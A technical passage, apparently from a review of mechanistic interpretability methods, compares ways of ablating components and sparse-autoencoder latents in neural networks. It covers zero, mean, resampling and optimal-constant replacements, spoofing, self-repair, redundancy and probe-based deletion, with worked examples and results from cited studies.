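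In the formulas below, $A(x)$ is a component's activation on prompt $x$, $A_t(x)$ is its value at token position $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a reference set of prompts.

| Replacement | Value used instead of $A(x)$ | What it keeps | Null hypothesis: the output measure stays the same on average when... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing | the component contributes nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[A(X')]$ | The average activation | the component stops varying |
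| Position-specific mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[A_t(X')]$ at each position $t$ | The average at each position | the component varies only with position |
| Resampling | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ | Whatever is constant across $\mathcal{D}$ | the activation comes from a random other prompt |
| Paired counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ | Whatever the two prompts share | the component no longer reflects the edited detail |
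| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + Z$, with $Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ | A blurred copy of the activation | noise of this size is added |
| Optimal constant | The constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | Whatever one constant can supply | the best constant takes over |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current prompt, and partial otherwise. Five of the seven replacements are total. Paired counterfactuals and noise are partial, because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original prompt and the noisy activation still contains the original activation.

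The difference between zero and the mean is easiest to see by splitting the activation into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, does:

$$A(x) = \bar{A} + \delta(x)$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average over prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation on prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a head pushes the output equally towards place names on every prompt like "The capital of France is". Zero ablation will show an effect, but mean ablation with a mean taken over prompts about capitals will not, because that mean includes the push. A mean over ordinary web text would include little of the push, so mean ablation would remove most of it. The reference set is therefore part of the null hypothesis too.

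*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes the same point about indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name should replace activations with zero. One who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name should use the mean activation.

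When prompts differ in length, the position-specific mean at the last position of the longest prompt is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by using one pooled mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they zero a component, they leave its activation unchanged at the padding token that starts every prompt, because that activation is always the same and attention heads attend to the token by default.

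The narrowest test replaces the activation with its value on a paired counterfactual prompt. Changing "France" to "Italy" in the prompt, for example, keeps the grammar, topic and length the same, so only information about the country changes. But someone has to design the pairs for each task, and for many behaviours no suitable edit exists, so this method is hard to use in a screen of thousands of latents on arbitrary text.

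### Averaging activations is not averaging effects

Mean ablation and resampling both use activations from other prompts, but they average at different stages. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network once, which gives $F(\mathbb{E}[A(X')])$. Resampling runs the network on each activation and then averages the outputs, which gives $\mathbb{E}[F(A(X'))]$. The two results are equal if $F$ is linear and usually differ otherwise.

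Suppose a feature has strength $a = 0$ on half the prompts and $a = 4$ on the other half, and a later neuron computes $F(a) = \max(0, a - 2)$. Without ablation, the neuron outputs 0 on the first half and 2 on the second.

| Replacement | New output | Change where $a = 0$ | Change where $a = 4$ | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Resampling, 0 or 4 | 0 or 2 | +1 on average | −1 on average | 0 | 2 |
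| Constant, 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The average activation of 2 does not exceed the neuron's threshold, so mean ablation turns the neuron off on every prompt. Resampling preserves its average output of 1.

With resampling, the average change in the output here is exactly zero, even though the feature fully determines the output, because shuffling activations between prompts only shuffles the outputs. Using the log-probability of the correct answer largely avoids this problem, since each prompt has its own correct answer and an activation from another prompt will often make a different answer more likely. Any measure of distance from the intact output, such as the squared change, also avoids it.

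The last row shows that the constant 3 gives the smallest squared change, even though the feature never takes that value. If the neuron were linear, with $F(a) = a/2$, the best constant would be the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant for squared error whenever the rest of the network is linear in the activation, but that it can be an arbitrarily bad choice in a nonlinear network.

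### The optimal constant

Li and Janson propose to search for the best constant directly:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\right)\right]$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

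They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the current prompt, as an ablation is supposed to, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a classifier with two possible inputs might rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. With that information deleted, a sensible output would be 50 per cent for each label, a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

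No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of the expected losses of the constants it could take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. So if another total ablation has a higher expected loss, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing.

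They compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, ablating one at a time on IOI prompts.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Paired counterfactual | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | 11% | 33% | 18% | 89% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with paired counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

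For the median component, the replacement value caused about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. The rankings of components were more stable than the sizes of their effects, except under zero ablation.

The optimal constant has drawbacks for a large screen. The researcher has to fit it on different prompts from those used in the test, or the effect will look too small. The loss also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a feature helps or hurts. Like the average size of an effect, it is informative only when compared with a margin or a control.

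Fitting the constants can also take a lot of compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, fits each constant in up to 1,000 steps of 20 prompts. Doing this for 16,384 latents could take 328 million prompt evaluations, 40 times the number in the running example. Each latent has only one strength to optimise, so trying a handful of values might be enough.

### Why sparse autoencoder latents are different

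Zeroing an attention head's output puts the network in an unusual state because that output is almost never exactly zero, whereas a latent is zero most of the time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses dictionaries in which roughly 100 of 16,384 latents are active on a token, so the average latent is zero on more than 99 per cent of tokens.

Mean ablation slightly activates a sparse latent on the many tokens where it was inactive. For example, a latent that fires with strength 50 on one token in 200 has a mean of 0.25, so mean ablation sets it to 0.25 at every position. This removes 49.75 units of the latent's direction from the token where it fires and adds 0.25 units to each of the other 199 tokens, which also totals 49.75.

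Many dictionaries, including Gemma Scope's, also set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. If this latent's threshold is above 0.25, its strength is never 0.25. Because the edit now changes the latent's strength on every prompt, the researcher can no longer skip runs in which the latent is inactive.

Zero is therefore the natural choice for most latents. The exception is a latent that fires on every prompt in a narrow set, such as one that fires on "capital" in "The capital of France is". Zero is an unusual value for that latent at that position, and zeroing it removes a contribution that is nearly the same on every prompt. Replacing the activation with its mean at that position tests whether its variation across prompts matters.

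A similar explanation may apply to the early result from Morcos and colleagues that zero did less damage than the mean. They ablated growing numbers of feature maps in an 11-layer image classifier whose hidden units used the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. Zero is a common value for such units, while a whole map held at its mean is probably uncommon.

### Removing one latent or replacing the whole activation

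There are two ways to use the dictionary in an ablation, and they give different activations:

$$h - a_j d_j = \sum_{k \neq j} a_k d_k + b + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{h}_{-j} = \sum_{k \neq j} a_k d_k + b$$

The expression on the left subtracts one latent and keeps the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The one on the right rebuilds the activation from the remaining latents, which also drops $\varepsilon$. In the Neuronpedia figures given earlier, dropping $\varepsilon$ alone raises the prediction loss by 0.11, about nine times the size of the −0.012 effect in the running example. If the researcher compared rebuilt activations with the unmodified model, the measured effect of each of the 16,384 latents would include this shift, and most latents would look relevant.

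Comparing two rebuilt runs, one with the latent and one without, removes most of the shift, but it measures the latent's effect in a degraded model. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the share of variance the dictionaries leave unexplained ranges from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22. The paper computes the error term $\varepsilon$ on the clean prompt and adds it back unchanged, so the model's outputs match the original exactly until a latent is ablated. Guo and colleagues also keep the error term.

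### Disagreements up to 2024

Most of the early comparisons concern circuits. A circuit is a subset of components thought to carry out a task, and researchers usually test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the intact model's performance remains. Since this replaces most of the network's activations at once, the choice of replacement matters a lot.

The best-known circuit for IOI recovered 87 per cent of the intact model's preference for the right name in its original evaluation, which used mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found systematically lower scores with resampling. When they also varied other details, such as which token positions to ablate, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent.

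In one of their cases the reason for the gap is clear. Pythia 2.8B had to name which of three sports a famous athlete played. Replacing all of the model's activations with their means gave about 33 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a paired prompt gave 0 per cent, because the athlete in that prompt always played a different sport.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Resampling leaves that information intact because it is the same for every input, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier benchmark had used zero ablation to define the correct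 circuit and resampling to search for it, so three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When resampling was used for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement value also affects how good a manual circuit looks. Automated search found smaller IOI circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss than the manual one under mean, resampling or counterfactual ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss when the replacement values were optimal constants.

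They also compared optimal constants with Gaussian noise in tests of factual recall. The researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores one part of the network to its clean state, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. Restoring the best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20 per cent with noise three times as large as the normal variation, and 43 per cent with an optimal constant. A set of middle layers recovered 7.0 per cent on average with noise but only 1.7 per cent with the constant, so noise had made importance appear spread over more layers.

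### What later work found

Several studies from 2026 report better agreement between replacement methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 points under mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between prompts in GPT-2 small. The first MLP block ranked highest of 24 component groups for factual recall under all three methods, although effect sizes depended on the replacement.

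*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is the broadest check, covering five models and six tasks. Its main finding is that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are not specific, because ablating another task's circuit hurts a task about as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of single neurons are much more specific. The study replaced ablated activations with zeros, then repeated the experiments with position-specific means from altered versions of the prompts. It selected the circuits with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

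| | Correlation of accuracy drops, zero and mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.97 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when the researcher ablates that task's circuit instead of another task's. The conclusions hold under both replacements, but the two agree less for the smaller units. Even the neuron circuits typically contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, so these correlations provide little evidence about the small effects of single latents.

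In a small experiment from May 2026, the methods gave very different results for a single connection. A researcher trained a dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, found a latent that fires when a word or phrase repeats, and ablated the attention heads in that layer to find which one drives it.

| Head | Change in the latent, zero ablation | Change in the latent, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
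| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 is the source, while mean ablation produces the largest change for head 2, in the opposite direction. The two may differ because head 3 supports the latent mainly through its average output, which only zero ablation removes. But the means were computed from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so mean ablation may have preserved some of the signal it was meant to remove. The result covers one latent in one model, and neither method establishes which head drives it.

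Other results suggest that no replacement is reliable everywhere. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation reduced performance from about 60 to about 50 whether it was applied to heads associated with reasoning or to heads of the base model, so it hardly distinguished the two sets. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Switching to optimal constants improved the match for some circuits in a code-documentation task but left large gaps on IOI.

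### Choosing one replacement and reporting a second

The replacement is part of the estimand, so a study's null hypothesis is undefined until the researcher chooses a replacement. Choosing it after seeing the results also gives each feature several chances to look relevant. The researcher should therefore fix the replacement, the reference set and the treatment of the error term $\varepsilon$ before running the main experiment. For latents on ordinary text, this usually means subtracting the latent's contribution and keeping $\varepsilon$.

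A second replacement is most useful if it removes something different from the first. If a latent has an effect under zero ablation but none under a position-specific mean, it probably matters through its constant contribution rather than its variation, which is a narrower claim than "the model uses this latent". A researcher can also require a latent to pass both tests. The larger of the two p-values is a valid p-value for the claim that both nulls are false, while using the smaller one would require a correction for running two tests.

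Two replacements may agree because they share a flaw. Li and Janson point out that the value of a neuron can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that the network would not produce naturally. In their comparison, mean ablation and resampling matched the counterfactual ranking equally well, yet both gave losses several times the optimal loss for the median component. A researcher who ran only those two would see similar rankings and no sign that most of the measured loss was spoofing. Comparing replacements can therefore show that a claim depends on the method, but it can't rule out that both losses reflect the same damage.

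## When an ablation measures damage, compensation or incomplete removal

If the researcher in the running example used 500,000 prompts instead of 500, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of about 32. The researcher would know every latent's average effect almost exactly, but could still draw the wrong conclusion. The edit may have disrupted later layers in a way that has little to do with the missing information. Other components may have compensated for the loss. The information may also still be present in a direction that the edit didn't change. Corrections for multiple tests deal with chance, so they can't remove these biases.

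### Activations that no prompt produces

An activation is off-distribution if the network would not produce it on any ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can create one. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A researcher swaps a single neuron between two prompts, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc, although both original activations were in it. With enough swaps, activations end up outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

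Moving activations outside their natural distribution does not always matter. If the next layer computes $Wh$ from the activation $h$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to $h$, the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious if the edit activates pathways that the network does not use on natural inputs, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not measure.

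Part of the damage from an ablation is spoofing, which Li and Janson describe in two forms. The replacement value may make the network treat the prompt like a different one, or it may contradict information that other components still carry. If an ablation removes one latent while a dozen others that normally fire with it stay active, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, so their response to it may not be sensible. Even the optimal constant may not remove all spoofing, because any constant may still convey information to later layers.

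Normalisation layers can spread the effect of an edit to parts of the activation that the edit left alone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the version used in their language model:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

$G$ is a fixed set of learned scale factors. With $G = 1$, RMS normalization turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Zeroing the first coordinate before normalization gives (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1.41). The second normalized coordinate is now 25 per cent larger, although the ablation didn't edit it. If that coordinate supports the right answer, its growth makes the ablation look less harmful than the loss of the first coordinate alone would be.

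The distortion can be worse if the normalisation computes its statistics over a whole sequence, because it then also carries information between positions. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) found that ablating a component in such a network also removes this path. The measured effect differed by roughly a factor of ten from the effect of retraining the network without the component. Transformers usually normalise each token position separately, so their normalisation does not carry information between positions.

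### The dormant-pathway illusion

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an edit that produces exactly the expected change, but through a pathway the network does not normally use. The edited direction combines a part that varies with the input but does not affect the output with a constant part that does affect it.

Three coordinates are enough for an example. Let the activation be $(c, 0, c)$, where $c$ is +1 if the next word should be "he" and −1 if it should be "she". The output is

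$$F(h) = 3h_2 + h_3,$$

and a positive value means "he". On natural inputs the second coordinate is always 0, so the third does all the work. Nothing reads the first.

1. The researcher tests the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. On a "he" prompt the activation is (1, 0, 1).
2. Removing its component along $d$ gives (½, −½, 1).
3. The output is now $3 \times (-½) + 1 = -½$, so the answer has changed to "she".

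The network's own computation uses neither of the coordinates that make up $d$, yet ablating $d$ reverses the answer on every prompt. With enough prompts, the p-value can be as small as the researcher likes. If both answers are equally common, mean ablation gives the same result, because the mean along $d$ is zero. Inserting the value from a "she" prompt gives an output of −2, which looks like even stronger evidence that the network uses $d$.

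Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold higher than any input it received on the benchmark prompts, so it stayed inactive and the model's answers did not change. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off to check whether the answer depended on them.

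They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping it between prompts changes the answer. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly from the planted pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. On a grammar task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Searching for the direction with the strongest effect can therefore favour illusions where they exist.

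In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range, although some more restricted searches in Qwen2.5-7B did produce suspicious cases, including 49 of 154 successes in one setting. These results are reassuring mainly about out-of-range neurons. In a positive control, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of planted cases of that kind, but no more than 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

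### Why distance is a weak warning sign

The obvious check is to measure how far an edited activation lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. By default it flags an activation when $D > 2$. For a Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, however, the average of $D^2$ is $d$. An ordinary activation with 768 dimensions would have a distance of about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the distance is rescaled first. The library then labels a flagged activation pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. A truly important component would get that label too.

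Liu and Chen tested whether distance separates successes that depend on a planted pathway from genuine ones. They report the probability that a randomly chosen planted success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, which is 0.5 for a useless measure. For distance to the nearest ordinary activation, this probability ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The planted successes were often closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer, while the genuine route often needs a larger edit.

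Their own test restricts every neuron in later layers to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the support for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations of neurons did better for each of these models on both tasks. It usually scored 0.73 to 0.85, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B it still scored 0.48, which is about chance.

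### Self-repair and standing counterweights

Compensation usually makes a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues studied compensation on factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely token (its score before conversion to a probability). The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced and everything downstream responds.

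Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the output and may also disrupt later layers, so the total effect should be at least as large as that contribution. "The Hydra Effect" found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In the paper's worked examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, and late MLP blocks that normally push down the most likely token pushed less. This compensation is called the Hydra effect. The model had not learned it from having units missing during training, because the training did not use dropout, which switches off random units.

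*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, measures self-repair for single attention heads from the changes in the logit and the direct effect. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, self-repair has made up 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads, across model sizes and families, on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, so ablation still caused a small loss. With enough prompts, a test of the point null can detect a drop of 0.3, but a minimum-effect test with a margin of 0.5 would miss it.

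*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensation is already present in the intact model and is not a reaction to the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 1.0 to the right answer and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, so the pair contributes 0.6. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, and the total effect is 0.6. The model seems to have repaired the other 0.4, but the second neuron has only stopped subtracting because the signal it responds to is gone. The ablation correctly measures what happens without the first neuron, but it understates that neuron's own contribution of 1.0.

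They tested this idea in four models that judge statements true or false. In each, they varied the signal in one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for the right answer, and measured how the contributions of later neurons and directions changed. They describe the contribution of a later direction $r$ as a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

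where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal and a negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, but in this experiment normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The evidence doesn't show that all self-repair works this way, because it comes mostly from a single task and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity.

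### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues also show how a standard ablation can do something quite different from removing a signal. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between the feature's activations on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, then setting the feature to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

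Suppose a feature has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. When the true statement is the prompt, a dose of 1 leaves it unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation of 5 with the partner's 3.

| Replacement | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the pair, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
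| Zero | −4 | +4 |

Zero ablation multiplies the signal by −4 on the true statement, which reverses it, and by 4 on the false statement. With activations of 4.1 and 3.9, it would multiply the signal by −40 and 40. Mean ablation over a whole dataset has a milder form of the same problem, because the dataset mean is rarely the midpoint of each pair.

Measuring the output at several doses shows whether the result depends on one extreme replacement. A smooth curve within the natural range is reassuring, but it does not establish the mechanism. In the dormant-pathway example, removing a fraction $k$ of the component along $d$ gives an output of $1 - 1.5k$ on a "he" prompt. This dose-response curve is a straight line, even though the effect comes from a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

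### Two sufficient pathways

When a behaviour is overdetermined, ablating a single feature may have no effect, because another pathway can produce it alone. Let $a$ equal 1 when feature A is active and 0 when it is ablated, and define $b$ the same way for feature B.

| How the network combines A and B | Output | Effect of ablating A | Effect of ablating B | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
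| Either is enough | $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Their contributions add | $(a+b)/2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both are needed | $ab$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first network, the point nulls for A and B are both true, so testing more prompts will not reveal the dependence, which can be detected only by ablating A and B together.

The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects in the first network and smaller in the third. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports a median ratio of joint to summed effects of 0.74 for pairs of latents in a model of gene activity. The paper calls this redundancy, but two interchangeable pathways would produce a ratio above 1. A ratio below 1 fits latents whose effects overlap, for example because they act on the same later latents.

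A backup may contribute little until the main component fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this preemption and notes that ablating one component at a time finds the main component but misses the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a backup head's direct contribution to naming the right person rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the primary heads were removed, while the contribution of a random comparison head stayed near zero.

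Single ablations can fail to change an answer because the effect is spread across several components, not only because it is overdetermined. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that make vision-language models answer from prior knowledge instead of the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and in 85.5 per cent of these cases no single-head ablation did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 per cent. But single ablations lowered the answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the effect was spread across the heads. Counting only changed answers would miss these contributions.

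It is hard to test every joint ablation. The 16,384 latents in the running example form about 134 million pairs, and ablating each pair on 500 prompts would take about 67 billion runs. Ablating the strongest features first and then repeating the screen on the rest takes far fewer runs, but this will miss two interchangeable features that both looked irrelevant in the first screen.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, state that a component is irrelevant to a task if replacing its activation causes no significant drop in performance. That inference fails under overdetermination, when more than one component is sufficient to maintain performance. Their procedure is safer than the statement because it removes components one at a time and doesn't restore them. If two components are interchangeable,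 the procedure removes the first one tested, which makes the second necessary, so the order of testing determines which one ends up in the circuit.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) decided against ablation in *Many Are My Names* because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest that several latents may carry the same concept, and that the model can recover the information from another token. They used steering instead to amplify and suppress latents. This avoids some of these false negatives, but it does not test necessity and it takes activations off-distribution.

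### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

An ablation that causes no damage and triggers no compensation may still leave its target in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examines a common test in which a researcher trains a linear probe to read a variable from the activations, deletes the probe's direction and measures the drop in task accuracy. A large drop supposedly shows that the model depends on the variable, and a small drop supposedly shows that it does not.

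Jiang checked whether the variable was gone by training a new probe on the edited activations. The main experiments used five kinds of small network and three tasks: parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even), combining permutations of three objects, and tracking the nesting depth of brackets. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 cases, and in 58 of them the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

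Suppose an activation stores a variable $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate gives $(0, y)$. The original probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs $y$.

Both patterns appeared in the experiments. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, although the nesting depth was still fully readable. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by 0 to 4.9 per cent.

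To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe, deleted its direction and trained another, until no linear probe beat chance or the number of deleted directions reached a limit. The cost is the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

If chance is 50 per cent, a fall from 99 to 64 per cent is a relative drop of about 0.71. Each result has a control that deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

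| Model and task | Drop, decodable subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, parity and permutations, nine of ten combinations | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Small Mamba, parity | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, brackets, 32 directions | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small LSTM, brackets, 32 directions | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.89 | 0.01 |
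| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on these tasks. Their parity results reverse the conclusion suggested by deleting single directions, that the readable information hardly mattered. In Mamba, the single direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it could hardly have been informative.

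The drops of 0.71 and 0.89 are averages over four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Removal was incomplete. Only 4 of 16 pretrained cases reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and on parity new probes still averaged 54 per cent accuracy in Pythia and 64 per cent in Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on what complete removal would cause. But damage from the deletions could have inflated the drops. The random subspaces match the deleted ones in number of directions but not in variance, so part of the difference may come from a larger disturbance. The bracket results show how harmful large deletions can be, since deleting random directions alone caused a drop of 0.42 in Pythia.

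Refitting a linear probe after an ablation takes little compute and can show that information survived. If the new probe fails, some of the information may still remain, because a linear probe misses anything encoded nonlinearly. In one run of the small Mamba on parity, the accuracy of new probes fell to 51 per cent after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. Either the model was using information that linear probes could not detect, or it did not depend on the information at that layer.

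For a latent, how much this check matters depends on the claim. Subtracting $a_j d_j$ removes that latent's contribution, and the average effect of doing so is a legitimate estimand even if other latents carry the same concept. But a researcher who finds no effect can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Ablating neurons by changing the input

A researcher can avoid off-distribution activations by changing the input until the network itself produces the ablated state. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) does this in small networks that sort points in the plane by quadrant. The method moves the input in small steps that lower the selected neurons' activations at equal rates, with as little movement as possible, until they reach zero. For a neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$, the point (2, 1) moves to (0, 1).

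This changes the estimand because moving the point affects every neuron that depends on $x$, even those that receive nothing from the ablated neuron. In one network that Bleher built by hand, the earliest links to appear ran in both directions between first-layer neurons and a later neuron that combines their outputs. The later neuron cannot affect the first layer, so these links show which neurons change together as the input moves, not how one neuron affects another.

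The method is also hard to scale. The number of candidate groups grows steeply with the number of neurons, and a path can get stuck before the selected neurons are silent. The method is also difficult to apply to text, which changes by whole tokens, so there is no continuous path from one prompt to another.

Bleher's main output is a structure of linked groups, in which suppressing some neurons together changes another. Trained networks had up to 365 of these groups for a single quadrant, compared with at most 23 in the hand-built ones. Randomly initialised networks gave structures of similar size to the trained ones, so the high counts are not good evidence that training created a rich internal organisation. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

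## Null baselines: random directions, matched features and randomised networks

A null baseline measures the effects of applying the same kind of ablation to things presumed not to matter, such as random directions. Without this comparison, an ablation effect is hard to interpret, because ablating something irrelevant might have a similar effect.

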